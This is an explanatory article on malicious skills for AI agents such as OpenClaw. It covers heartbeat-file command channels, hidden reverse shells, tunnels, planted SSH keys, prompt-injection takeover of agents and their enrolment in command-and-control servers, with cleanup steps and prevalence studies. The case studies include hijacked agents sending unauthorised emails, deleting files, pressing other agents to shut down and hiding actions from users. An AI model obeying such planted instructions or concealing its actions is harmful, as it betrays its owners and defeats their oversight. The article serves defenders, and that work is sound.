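A user can read a skill carefully and approve its heartbeat entry, and the agent can still receive a malicious instruction after that. Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* describes a skill that was harmless when the user installed it from GitHub. Its setup steps had the user add one line to HEARTBEAT.md, which pointed to a maintenance routine in the skill's folder. The routine had the agent check for updates and apply any procedure changes the publisher had announced.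 The publisher could later announce a harmful instruction, and the agent would follow it at a subsequent heartbeat.

This route avoided three of OpenClaw's defences. ClawHub had not scanned the skill because it came from GitHub, and a scan at installation would have found nothing malicious anyway. OpenClaw marks text from web pages and emails as untrusted, but it did not mark files in the workspace, where the update arrived. The harmful part was ordinary prose, which scanners that look for dangerous code tend to miss.

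When Terra Security reported the problem, OpenClaw did not accept that it was a vulnerability. The project treats HEARTBEAT.md and the other workspace files as trusted by design. OpenClaw argued that a user who points HEARTBEAT.md to someone else's routine has chosen to trust that person. Terra Security replied that the user had approved the text present at installation, which a third party could later replace. It considers the agent's reasoning flawed because the agent treats text that an outsider can change as a trusted procedure. OpenClaw did agree that malicious prose is harder for code scanners to detect.

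OpenClaw has a reasonable case on the narrow question of whether this is a vulnerability. Nobody bypassed a password, a permission or a sandbox, and the user added the line. People who let any program update itself take a similar risk by trusting its publisher. If OpenClaw treated every such arrangement as a vulnerability, it would have to ban skills from having an update source.

But the reply assumes that users understand how much they are agreeing to. Someone who adds a line for a status check is unlikely to realise that it lets the publisher give the agent any order in future. OpenClaw's security guide advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them, but Terra Security's routine lets an outsider modify one. So Terra Security is right about the danger, even if OpenClaw is right not to call this a vulnerability. It would be safer to keep the skill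 at a fixed version until the user had read and approved the changes.

OpenClaw's update command provides some protection, but only for skills that ClawHub tracks. It checks community releases before downloading them and refuses those that ClawHub has marked as malicious. By default, it also skips skills whose files have changed locally. The command does not update skills installed directly from Git, which *Skills CLI* calls "unmanaged". A publisher who wants such a skill to update automatically therefore has a plausible reason to include a routine like the one in Terra Security's test.

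A campaign in July 2026 showed that attackers do change skills after publishing them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traced six skills on the registry skills.sh that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On July 5 they were exact copies of the real skills, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On July 11, when the six together showed 46,600 installs, the publisher added a setup document with instructions to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys.

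The total had passed 1.7 million installs by early August. The number of victims is unknown because one person can account for several installs, and the total combines several skills that referred to one another. Unlike Terra Security's test, the campaign did not rely on a heartbeat to deliver the change, so someone who installed a clean copy on July 5 and never updated it would not have received the malicious document. With a heartbeat entry like the one in the test, the publisher could have reached those early users too.

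### Why a registry can't clean installed copies

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and their source code within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. This stopped new installations from those pages but didn't affect existing ones, because installing a skill copies its files to the user's machine and the agent then reads that copy. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity Labs' warning that earlier users have to remove the skills themselves.

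ClawHub's moderation has the same limit. According to OpenClaw, when the registry hides or revokes a listing, the skill becomes unavailable on its public installation pages. An owner can check ClawHub's current verdict on an installed version, but has to think to do it. A registry that could delete a skill remotely would still need to find every heartbeat entry, hook and scheduled job the skill had left behind.

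Skills can also keep spreading after they are removed. In February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reported that ClawHub's public backup on GitHub still contained malicious skills that the registry had deleted. People who copied the whole backup also received those skills. For their research, Guo and colleagues recovered deleted skills from the change history that Git keeps for each file.

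### Cleaning an agent host

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* (September 2026) advises owners who suspect a break-in to contain the problem, replace credentials, review logs and settings, and collect evidence. Its containment steps are to stop the Gateway, close it to outside connections and restrict who can message the agent. Stopping the Gateway also stops its heartbeats. But a separate process that has already connected to an attacker would keep running, and closing the Gateway to outsiders doesn't affect outbound connections. The procedure also doesn't cover context files, scheduled jobs or hooks.

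An owner should not ask the affected agent to clean up, because OpenClaw would load the altered files into the model's instructions again, and the model might follow them or report that everything is fine. It is safer to stop the agent and inspect the files with an ordinary text editor. The ordered cleanup steps below cover the places described above.

1. Isolate the host. Disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because a restart would erase evidence about running programs. For a rented cloud machine, block its traffic from the provider's control panel, using a different computer.

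2. Keep the logs. Save a list of running processes and open connections, then copy the Gateway's log, the session transcripts and the suspicious skill to separate storage. OpenClaw puts the Gateway's log in a temporary folder by default, and many systems empty that folder on restart. The transcripts can include heartbeats that the chat window hid, but they may also contain passwords, so the copies need protection. Save the router's or firewall's records too. In the Paperclip campaign, the downloaded program was deleted after it ran, so a search of the disk could find nothing even though the theft had succeeded.

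3. Stop the processes. Shut down the Gateway, any other agents and any program that nobody can account for. Do this before repairing files, since a process that is still running could put a deleted entry back.

4. Delete the skill and restore the context files and schedules. Use copies from before the skill's installation. A copy from just before the first suspicious event may already contain a harmless-looking line like the one in Terra Security's test. Check HEARTBEAT.md, AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, BOOT.md, the memory files and any skills that the agent wrote itself. Then check OpenClaw's scheduled jobs, the operating system's schedules and startup files, and the hooks of every agent program on the machine. If there is no trustworthy copy of a context file, writing a short new one is safer than trying to find every bad line in the old one.

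5. Revoke credentials from a clean machine. New passwords typed on the affected host could go straight to the attacker. Replace API keys, messaging tokens and the keys to remote servers, make sure that the old ones no longer work, and sign out of all open browser sessions. Zenity Labs recommends replacing every credential within reach unless the owner can rule out that the malicious program ran. On a Mac or Linux machine, the Paperclip program checked 127 locations for secrets, so replacing only the keys that the agent normally used would not be enough. If a second person is available, they can start this step as soon as the host is offline, because stolen keys work from anywhere.

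6. Rebuild the host if an attacker had a shell on it. Reinstall the operating system or create a new machine from a trusted image, then bring back documents but not old programs, settings or skills. Someone with a shell could have changed anything that the user's account could change, and no checklist can cover all of it. Zenity Labs also advises treating the host as compromised if the malicious program ran, even without evidence of a shell. The same caution makes sense for an enrolled agent that ran unknown commands from a server. If complete transcripts show that an agent in a network such as ClawSwarm only read job listings, the first five steps are probably sufficient.

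## How does a skill open a remote shell or tunnel?

A skill can give an attacker a shell when the agent runs one of its scripts. The script opens the connection itself, so the agent doesn't have to be enrolled with a server first. The best-documented example is better-polymarket, a ClawHub skill that looked up odds on the prediction market Polymarket. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the security company Koi's audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, gave an early account of it, and VirusTotal published a closer analysis a few days later.

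### The hidden shell in better-polymarket

Most of the skill was legitimate. VirusTotal counted more than 460 lines of valid code that queried a real market-data service and formatted the results, so a user who asked for the odds on an election would probably have received them.

About 180 lines into the script, however, one line fetched text from the attacker's server and passed it to the host's shell to run. The text was a second command, which opened a reverse shell. The skill's files never contained that command, so the attacker could have replaced it with any other program without changing the skill. Koi and VirusTotal learned what the server delivered by querying it themselves.

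The two reports differ on what triggered the shell. Koi says the malicious line ran during an ordinary market search. VirusTotal traced the trigger to a harmless-sounding function, "warmup", which the script called as soon as it started, before reading the agent's request. Even running the script just to see its help text would have opened the shell.

Both accounts can be right, because both place the malicious line in the same search function, which "warmup" also called. VirusTotal's version matters more to a defender because asking the program for its help text, normally a sensible precaution with unfamiliar software, was enough to compromise the machine. Opening the script in a text editor or reading SKILL.md would have been safe, since neither runs any code.

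The command started the shell as a background process and detached it from the agent's session, so the shell could keep running after the task ended. The operating system may send a session's programs a stop signal when the session closes, but the command made the process ignore it. Even if someone stopped the process or restarted the machine, the next use of the skill could have opened a new shell.

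The attacker also didn't need to install a remote-control program. Bash, a shell found on most Linux and Mac computers, can open network connections itself, and the command used this feature. Antivirus software that looks for known malicious files would have had little to find. But the command probably would not have run on a Windows machine without Bash.

Training the model to refuse malicious instructions would not have helped, because it was told to look up some odds. It might have detected the malicious line by reading the whole script first, but agents often run a skill's scripts without reading them in full.

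Koi found the same hidden line in a second skill, polymarket-all-in-one. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a separate analysis by the response team of a Chinese security company, also identified a reverse shell in that skill. Antiy CERT attributes four malicious packages to the publisher of better-polymarket, though not all four necessarily opened shells. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal names a victim.

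Koi classed only these two of the 341 malicious skills it found as hidden backdoors. Nearly all the others told users to install a fake prerequisite, which on Macs was a password stealer. Backdoors may be rarer partly because somebody has to type into an interactive shell, while a stealer collects files from thousands of machines automatically. VirusTotal thought the fixed server address in better-polymarket pointed to a person working by hand or to a simple command-and-control program.

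Attacks that open a shell and attacks that steal passwords are not always easy to tell apart. The security company Snyk described a second reverse-shell campaign on ClawHub, with skills named "clawhub" and "clawdhub1" that kept their malicious logic outside SKILL.md. One variant had nearly 100 installations. Snyk advised users to block a server address that Koi had seen delivering the Mac password stealer. The attackers may have used one server for several programs, so they could have stolen passwords from a host that contacted it, opened a shell there, or done both.

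### How a tunnel reaches a local service

A remote tunnel gives outsiders access to a service on the host instead of a command line. Suppose a developer is building a website that runs on port 3000 of a laptop. A port is a number that identifies a network service on a computer.

1. The developer, or an agent acting for them, starts a tunnel client on the laptop and tells it to use port 3000.
2. The client connects to a relay on the internet.
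3. The relay assigns a public address to the connection. Some relays require an account for this, while others give temporary addresses to anyone.
4. A visitor opens the public address, and the relay sends the visitor's request down the connection that the client already has open.
5. The client passes the request to port 3000 and returns the website's reply by the same route.

The request in the last step comes from the laptop itself, so limiting the service to local connections does not keep the visitor out. Many local services also have no password, because their developers assumed that only the machine's user could reach them.

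The public address is a weak substitute for a password. A long random web address is hard to guess, but people forward links and browsers save them. Some relays provide only a port number on a shared server, which is much easier to guess. The relay's operator may also be able to read the traffic, unless the visitor and the local service encrypt it end to end.

A tunnel closes when its client stops, so a skill must keep the client running or restart it to maintain access, for example with a scheduled job. An attacker can run commands through the tunnel only if it leads to a service that accepts them. If it leads to a static web page, the attacker can just read the page.

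### Shells, development servers and the agent's controls

SSH is the usual service for logging in to a remote machine's command line. A tunnel to SSH gives an attacker a full shell only after a successful login, so a malicious skill also has to supply a password or key.

An automated audit on skills.sh describes a skill that opens both a remote shell and a tunnel. The skill's instructions call for running a downloaded script with administrator rights. The script creates or uses an account, opens a tunnel to SSH with a program called bore, and sends the account's password to a web address. The audit rates this critical and calls it a "reverse-tunnel backdoor".

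The skill may have an ordinary purpose, though the rating is understandable. According to the same audit, the skill also starts a small server that receives such passwords and uses them to log in over SSH. This looks like a tool for managing remote computers, where the user would run the script on a distant machine and that machine would send its login details back to the user's agent. Doing this on the user's own server is careless, but the same script would be a backdoor if someone tricked another person into running it on their machine.

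A development server usually exposes less than SSH does. It shows an unfinished website to the person building it, often without a login. A stranger might see test data, or error messages that reveal passwords and parts of the source code. Some development servers also include a debugging console that runs code typed into the browser, and exposing that console is nearly as serious as exposing a shell.

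Etteib and colleagues found a possible case of abuse in a cluster of four skills, which they describe only as "dev tunnel, payment fraud". The skills had innocuous names and apparently unrelated authors, but they all led to one live, attacker-controlled domain. The researchers' detector found them, but the same language model missed them when given each skill in full.

It is unclear from the description whose machine the tunnel exposed. The skills may have opened tunnels to development servers on their victims' hosts. Or the attacker may have run a fake payment service on their own computer and used a tunnel to give it a public address. The shared domain fits the second explanation better, since tunnels from several victims would normally have separate addresses. In that case, the skills could have stolen payments without giving anyone access to the victims' hosts. The study lists only three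 disguised skills under C2 and remote tunnels, so at least one of these four must belong to another category, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The third kind of service is the agent's own control interface, which can be more useful to an attacker than a shell. OpenClaw's Gateway serves a web dashboard where the owner talks to the agent and changes its settings. *OpenClaw Security Guide* (Dragos, 2026) explains that OpenClaw treats everyone who logs in to the Gateway as a trusted operator. It has no lower level of access for someone who should only read messages.

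MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, investigated what happens when an agent's interface is reachable from the internet. It found that an attacker could read the configuration files and collect the credentials for every connected service. The attacker could then use chat messages to make the agent's skills run commands with administrator rights inside the container. A tunnel to the interface would carry the same risk if no login were required or the attacker had the password.

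Dragos describes a flaw that let attackers get past the Gateway's login. A prepared link made the dashboard send an attacker the Gateway's access token, a string that works like a password. The attack worked even if the Gateway accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser ran on the same machine and could reach it. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, but an owner who opens a tunnel to the Gateway still relies heavily on the token staying secret.

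### Planted keys and hostile proxies

A skill can also give an attacker a way in without opening a connection to them. VirusTotal found a weather skill called evilweather whose SKILL.md included a short command for trying it out. The command printed the weather in London, then added the attacker's public key to the list of SSH keys accepted for logging in as root, the Linux administrator account. Anyone with the matching private key can then log in without a password. The command hid any error from this change, so the user would have seen a normal weather report even if it failed.

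The key works only if the host runs an SSH service that the attacker can reach. VirusTotal says many small containers don't, and a laptop behind a home router usually doesn't either. The command must also run as root to change root's list. Agents in containers often run as root, but containers are the hosts least likely to offer SSH. The attack would work best on a rented server with a public address, where the owner uses SSH for maintenance and has given the agent root access. VirusTotal calls evilweather a proof of concept but has no doubt about the author's intent.

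An attacker who has planted an SSH key still needs a way to reach the machine, and a tunnel to SSH provides one, even through a home router. VirusTotal doesn't report that evilweather opened a tunnel, but a defender who finds either an unknown key or an unexplained tunnel to SSH should check for the other.

Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that uses an attacker's proxy but provides no such route to the host. The skill's text contains the proxy's address and login details. According to the researchers, the attacker could see data including share names, portfolio identifiers and session tokens. The skill is hard for a code scanner to recognise because it runs no shell commands and reads no local files.

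The claim that the attacker can read and change everything holds only for unencrypted requests, or for a program that doesn't check whether it is talking to the real website. Most websites encrypt their traffic with HTTPS, and a proxy of this type normally passes encrypted data along without being able to read it. The attacker would then learn which services the agent contacts, and when, but not its portfolio.

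When requests are unencrypted, the attacker could also put a prompt injection in the returned market data, which the agent's model reads. If the model followed the injection and had shell access, a hostile proxy could give the attacker much wider control. Etteib and colleagues do not report that this happened.

### Telling remote access from a backdoor

Agent owners have good reasons to use tunnels, such as opening the dashboard from work when the agent runs on a computer at home. Dragos advises against exposing the Gateway to the public internet and recommends an SSH tunnel or Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. Both methods check who the visitor is before any traffic reaches the dashboard, while a public relay address may let anyone try to connect.

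Some registry skills set up tunnels openly. One on skills.sh explains how to connect a program called Poke to MCP servers, which supply tools to an agent, and how to set up a tunnel to a server on the user's machine. Its automated audit rates the risk as medium because outside servers could send text or tools that change what the agent does. The audit does not label the tunnel a backdoor, although its traffic could look much like that of the SSH skill that the registry's audit rated as critical.

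To tell proper use from abuse, a defender can ask who requested the tunnel, what it exposes, who can log in, and who owns the relay account.

If the relay account belongs to the machine's owner or their employer, they can usually see the tunnel in the relay's control panel and close it. A skill that comes with a stranger's account details is much more suspicious, because the stranger may control the tunnel's public address and who can connect through it. Many relays don't require an account, and developers use them for quick tests, so an anonymous tunnel is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

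The tunnel client's settings normally include the port number of the exposed service, and the operating system can show which program is using that port. A tunnel to a half-finished web page may be harmless, but one to SSH, a shared folder or the Gateway needs a specific reason. An MCP server whose tools can read files or run commands deserves the same care as SSH, even if the skill openly describes the tunnel.

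A login page is reassuring only if the owner controls the passwords and keys behind it. The SSH skill on skills.sh used a password, but its script sent it elsewhere. The owner can open the public address from a phone on a mobile network to see what a stranger would see. This test will reveal a missing login but not a second account or a planted key, so the owner also has to check the lists of users and keys on the host.

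The most useful thing to find out about a tunnel is probably who asked for it. A user who installs a weather skill has not asked for remote access to their computer. The session transcript may show whether the idea came from the user, the text of a skill or the model. A tunnel that was the model's idea can be innocent. For example, if a user asks the model to show a draft website to a colleague, a tunnel is a reasonable way to do that. But the user may not realise that the page is now public, or that the tunnel will stay open after the colleague has seen it.

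The request must also come from someone entitled to make it. An administrator can approve the SSH skill for a server they manage. But if a user pastes the skill's script into a terminal because a stranger offered to fix their computer, the user has agreed to run the script, but probably not to give the stranger a login.

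## What can an attacker do with an enrolled agent or an open tunnel?

An enrolled agent, a reverse shell and a remote tunnel differ in how directly the attacker controls the host, whose permissions apply and what evidence remains.

| | Enrolled agent | Reverse shell | Remote tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | Tasks in ordinary language | Shell commands | Traffic for the exposed service, such as web requests or a login |
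| What carries it out | The model, using the agent's tools | The host's shell | The exposed service |
| Whose permissions apply | Those of the agent's user account, plus any online accounts it can use | Those of the account that started the shell, usually the agent's | Those of the service, or of the account the attacker logs in to |
| What happens when the agent stops | Tasks wait until it runs again | The shell can stay open | The tunnel can stay open |
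| What record is left | The session transcript, often with the order itself, and any altered context files | A process and a connection, but often little of what the attacker typed | The tunnel program, its connection to the relay, and the service's own logs if it keeps any |

An enrolled agent and a shell give an attacker overlapping permissions. The shell usually runs under the same user account as the agent, so it can read the same files. But an agent with a logged-in mailbox can read the mail at once, while an attacker with a shell first has to find the login token on the disk. A tunnel to OpenClaw's dashboard lets the attacker give the agent orders in ordinary language, without waiting for it to check in.

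Stopping the agent stops only the work that needs the model. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes an attack on a decoy server that appeared to run Ollama, a program for hosting language models. The attacker asked the server to download and run an installer for remote-control malware. The malware could run commands with the permissions of the account that owned the Ollama process. A scheduled job checked every 15 minutes whether the malware needed restarting, and shutting down Ollama would not have removed it.

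### What changes when orders are in plain language

Suppose an attacker wants a company's latest invoices. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker has to find where the mail is stored, get access to it and write commands to extract the right messages. The attacker can simply tell an enrolled agent to find the invoices and send them. The agent already has the mailbox login and a tool for sending files, and the model works out the steps. The same order could work on a Windows laptop and a Linux server.

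The agent's actions may also look like its normal work. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues warn in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that an attacker could use a hijacked email assistant to send messages from the victim's account in the victim's writing style. A colleague who received one would have no technical reason to doubt it.

An attacker can also disguise orders as ordinary content in a document that the agent consults. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether someone other than the owner could keep control of an agent by editing such an outside document. This person added invented special days with their own rules. On the "Agents' Security Test Day", the agent was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it emailed one of them to try. It also removed users from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails and shared the altered document with other agents without being told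 to.

Attackers already give goals to their own AI agents. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, looks for the flaw, writes an attack and runs it without human involvement. The attackers ran this system themselves rather than hijacking a victim's agent, but the case makes it plausible that a hijacked agent could also carry out a complicated goal.

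### Agent Commander

In March 2026, a security researcher demonstrated a C2 server that gives agents all their orders in natural language. *Agent Commander*, a post on the researcher's blog Embrace The Red, describes how prompt injection connected three products to the server: OpenClaw through a malicious email, Kimi Claw through a document it analysed, and NanoClaw through a website it visited. None of these attacks used a skill, although the post mentions malicious skills as another way to connect agents.

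The researcher used HEARTBEAT.md to make OpenClaw check in regularly, as HiddenLayer had in February. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the prompt injection created a scheduled task instead. The researcher could then give the enrolled agents tasks from one dashboard.

Ordered to look around its machine, Kimi Claw reported the running processes. OpenClaw opened an Outlook inbox, took a screenshot and uploaded it to the server. The post also suggests longer tasks, such as finding and leaking source code or running an influence campaign, but gives no results for them. An agent on a long task could work for hours without contacting the server, and the researcher expects future hijacked agents to check in only occasionally.

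Control of the agents was unreliable. Agents sometimes followed only part of the planted instructions, and one eventually stopped following the heartbeat instructions. Another noticed the planted instruction while summarising its daily notes for a memory file, some time after the attack had succeeded. The researcher's post doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

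Such failures matter less to an attacker with a thousand agents than to one who needs a particular company's files. An agent that carries out only part of an order may still do the victim just as much harm. For example, an agent told to copy some files and then delete them might only delete them.

The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, was better at catching the attacks, but the researcher found reliable ways around it after some testing. OpenClaw users can run heartbeats on a cheaper model, but the researcher advises against this because weaker models are easier to deceive, and suggests running the heartbeat less often instead. NanoClaw didn't specify a model by default, so its software fell back on a very old one, which made the attack easy.

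Products differ widely in how often they obey hostile requests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested six products in more than 1,200 rounds. The overall attack success rate was 16 per cent for MaxClaw, 19 per cent for OpenClaw, 41 per cent for KimiClaw and 55 per cent for QClaw. Early steps such as exploring the system succeeded far more often, mostly 50 to 100 per cent of the time. Agents are therefore more likely to obey an order to describe the host, like the one in Agent Commander, than most other hostile orders.

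Embrace The Red calls its group of enrolled agents a "prompt-based botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. In July, Cawley (2026) reported in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* that researchers had found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to another way of building one, which exploits models' tendency to invent facts. These findings show what researchers could do and are not evidence that criminals have built a botnet from agents.

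### Control through an added chat account

An attacker can also control an agent through the chat apps its owner uses to give it work. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrates this with an employee who runs OpenClaw on a workstation and connects it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace accounts. The agent processes a document that begins with ordinary business text but contains malicious instructions further down. It follows the instructions and adds a Telegram bot the attacker has prepared, then puts the attacker's account on the list of permitted senders.

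The attacker could then message the agent much as its owner would. In the demonstration, the agent found files on the employee's machine, sent their contents to an outside server and permanently deleted the originals.

Through the Telegram bot, the attacker can send an order at any time and read the answer in the same chat, whereas an agent enrolled by a skill such as ClawSwarm 2.0.0 fetches its tasks on a schedule. A model may hesitate over instructions in a downloaded document, but an order sent through the bot carries more authority because it comes from a permitted sender, which is how an owner normally assigns work.

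The traces are instead in OpenClaw's settings, in the list of connected chat services and permitted senders. An owner who checks HEARTBEAT.md for a strange server address would find nothing wrong. The initial document matters less, because Zenity Labs thinks third-party skills could carry the same malicious instructions.

At first, removing the bot would have ended the attacker's access. The researchers then had the agent create a Windows scheduled task that changed SOUL.md every two minutes, adding an instruction to fetch further orders from an outside server. This enrolled the agent with the server, so the attacker no longer needed the bot. If the owner had restored SOUL.md but missed the scheduled task, the task would have added the instruction again within two minutes.

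Finally, the researchers told the agent to download and run Sliver, a conventional remote-control program. This let them search the file system and steal data without going through the model, so the agent could no longer stop them by refusing.

Zenity Labs did all of this without exploiting a software flaw, and it saw no safeguards in OpenClaw designed to block prompt injection. OpenClaw has since limited the settings that agents can change with its configuration tool. That may block the first step, but an agent with an unrestricted shell might still be able to change the settings another way.

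### How security researchers classify this kind of control

An attacker can use an AI agent already on a victim's system for command and control. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this technique as AML.T0108, *AI Agent*. The attacker may use prompt injection to change the agent's behaviour and rely on its tools to fetch and carry out orders. Changes to the agent's configuration or context can make the control last. The attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user.

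Agent Commander and the added Telegram bot fit this definition. The hidden shell in better-polymarket does not, because the agent only started a script and did not help carry out the later commands. ClawSwarm 2.0.0 uses much the same mechanism, but the definition concerns an adversary, and there is no evidence that ClawSwarm's operator is one.

The classification does not yet give defenders much practical help. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to the files, processes and network traffic they affect, but the D3FEND page for AML.T0108 has no such links yet.

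Brodt and colleagues place command and control in a longer sequence. They use "promptware" for prompts that work like malware, and they divide a promptware attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access, in which the malicious instructions reach the model.
2. Privilege escalation, in which the attacker gets around the model's safety training.
3. Reconnaissance, in which the model finds out what it can reach.
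4. Persistence, in which the instructions survive beyond one exchange.
5. Command and control.
6. Lateral movement, in which the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. Actions on the objective, such as stealing data.

Attackers can skip stages, including command and control. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches the attacker's instructions from the internet. ClawSwarm's heartbeat entry meets both conditions because it stays in a local file and tells the agent to download instructions. A one-time theft requires neither persistence nor fetched instructions. Of the 36 incidents and studies in the paper, only one began with a skill file. That attack, on Claude Cowork, stole files without setting up command and control.

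Only two of the 36 cases used prompts alone for command and control. In the first, from October 2024, a researcher stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a GitHub page. The other was Reprompt, a January 2026 attack in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from an attacker's server during a session. In several other cases, the attacker used prompt injection to run code and then installed ordinary remote-control malware, as Zenity Labs later did with Sliver.

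This suggests that attackers who can run code on a machine have little reason to keep depending on a model. The attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot stole data without obtaining a shell, so they had to work through the model. However, the count of two is probably out of date. The collection ends in January 2026, before HiddenLayer's demonstration and Agent Commander, and prompt-based control is more useful in agents with a heartbeat, a shell and the user's accounts than it was in a chatbot.

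### Symantec's honeypot

Criminals have also tried to give orders to other people's AI systems. The security company Symantec observed this with a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attacks so researchers can study them. The honeypot imitated an AI service that anyone on the internet could use without logging in.

In the summer of 2026, a hostile AI agent found the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The instructions defined about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling a botnet. The model was to find targets, break in and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The instructions also described reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, to make a commercial model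 less likely to refuse.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) explains that the hijacked model plans the attack while the attackers' own software carries it out against other victims. The attackers did not get in through a skill. The model's owner pays for the computing, but the attackers don't necessarily gain access to the owner's files. An enrolled agent, by contrast, supplies both the model and the tools, and it already has access to its owner's data.

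The honeypot recorded the instructions but did not run the tools, so the case is evidence only of an attempted attack. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* describes the hostile agent as already "recruiting other agents", but notes that Symantec gives no number of victims. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests. Most were searches for exposed models or configuration files and attempts to use stolen keys, so the total does not measure how widely this agent operated.

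Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* also reports that three separate operators used its decoy servers as the model behind their own tools between March and May 2026. Two ran automated systems for finding and testing security weaknesses. The third used an OpenAI Codex agent with a persona meant to stop the model from refusing. Together with Symantec's report, this is good evidence that attackers look for models they can use at someone else's expense, but neither report shows criminals directing agents through malicious skills.

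### What limits the damage?

After a malicious skill has run, an attacker can do less if the agent runs in a container, uses an account without administrator rights, has separate credentials, or needs human approval for sensitive actions. Restricting outbound connections can also cut the agent off from its command-and-control server.

A container keeps the agent's files and processes apart from the rest of the computer. If the container holds only one project folder, an attacker who controls the agent should not be able to read family photographs stored elsewhere on the computer. But the agent still needs its logins and an internet connection, and the attacker can use both from inside the container.

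The owner also has to set the boundary where the agent can't change it. MITRE investigated the prepared-link attack on OpenClaw's Gateway and found that, besides stealing an access token, an attacker could change OpenClaw's configuration to turn off user confirmation, leave the closed environment and run commands directly on the host. The project has since fixed the flaw.

Dividing work between several agents does not fully solve the problem. Embrace The Red gives the example of a confined agent that reads an email and sends a summary to the main agent. If the summary includes a malicious instruction, the main agent, which has wider permissions, may follow it. The researcher also found sandboxes complicated to set up and said basic uses stopped working, which may explain why some owners do without them.

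The researcher's own OpenClaw runs on a separate machine, under an account without administrator rights. An attacker who controls such an account normally can't change system files or add a login key for root, which the evilweather skill tried to do. But the attacker can still edit HEARTBEAT.md, create scheduled jobs under that account, open a reverse shell and run a tunnel program. If the agent shares the owner's everyday account, the attacker can also read the owner's documents and browser data without administrator rights.

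Giving an agent separate credentials limits the damage an attacker can do to the owner's online accounts. The researcher gives the agent its own inbox and other accounts, so an attacker who controls it can't delete the owner's personal email. The agent can still leak any message the owner forwards to it, and it can deceive people who are used to hearing from it. If the owner shares a calendar or folder with the agent's account, the attacker can access that too.

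Even an agent with no access to personal accounts usually needs a key or login for a language model, and a thief can run up large bills with it. Help Net Security reports that attackers have broken into companies' cloud systems and used their AI services, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. In the worst case, the charges reached $1 million in total. A personal account would normally have a lower spending limit, but the owner should check it.

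Human approval can stop an enrolled agent before it sends a file or deletes a folder. The agent program has to enforce the approval step, because a model that is only told to ask first may follow an attacker's instruction not to. Brodt and colleagues recommend requiring approval for high-impact actions and changes to long-term memory, but warn that people make mistakes. A request to upload a report looks the same whether the owner or an attacker ordered it. Owners are also unlikely to require approval for reading files, so an attacker could still learn a lot about the machine.

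The owner may also have a chance to refuse the script that opens a reverse shell, but approval has little effect after that.

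## How often are such skills found, and do scanners catch them?

Researchers have confirmed hundreds of malicious skills but classified very few as command and control. Etteib and colleagues collected 134,934 skills from three registries in 2026: 102,194 from LobeHub, 30,228 from ClawHub and 2,512 from skills.sh. They reviewed 359 skills that automatic scanning had flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 49 were barely disguised, some with words such as "stealer" in their titles, and the other 82 were disguised as useful tools.

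The researchers sorted the 82 disguised skills by main goal. Three enrolled the agent with a C2 server or opened a remote tunnel. Of the others, 35 stole credentials, 34 were malicious installers, four disabled safety controls, four monitored the user's conversations and two planted prompt injections.

### Why three is not a prevalence estimate

Three in 134,934 is about one skill in 45,000, but the real share could be much higher. Reviewers checked only the flagged skills by hand, leaving 134,575 unchecked, and the scanner had missed nearly half of the planted attacks in a laboratory test. The researchers had also set its threshold high so that reviewers wouldn't waste time on false alarms.

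Of the 359 flagged skills, the two reviewers judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be security-testing tools and 27 to be false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121. The study reports a precision of 83 per cent, which is 131 out of 158 and leaves out the disputed skills. Precision would be 90 per cent if all the disputed skills were malicious and 47 per cent if all were harmless. Reviewers may be especially likely to disagree about skills that enrol agents, since some, like ClawSwarm, do so openly and without clear signs of harmful intent.

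Sorting skills by a single main goal also hides some cases. Installers whose programs later contact a C2 server are counted under other goals, as is at least one of the four "dev tunnel" skills. The researchers did not sort the 49 undisguised skills by goal.

Attacks in scripts were outside the study's main scope because its detector reads the text of SKILL.md. The detector was not designed to find attacks like the reverse shell in better-polymarket's script.

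The count is also so small that, by chance, a similar collection could easily have contained one such skill or eight. Still, the three cases show that people publish disguised skills of this kind on open registries.

### What other researchers counted

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills instead of only reading them. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a closed container with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. One publisher produced 85 of the malicious skills, and all 85 imitated well-known brands.

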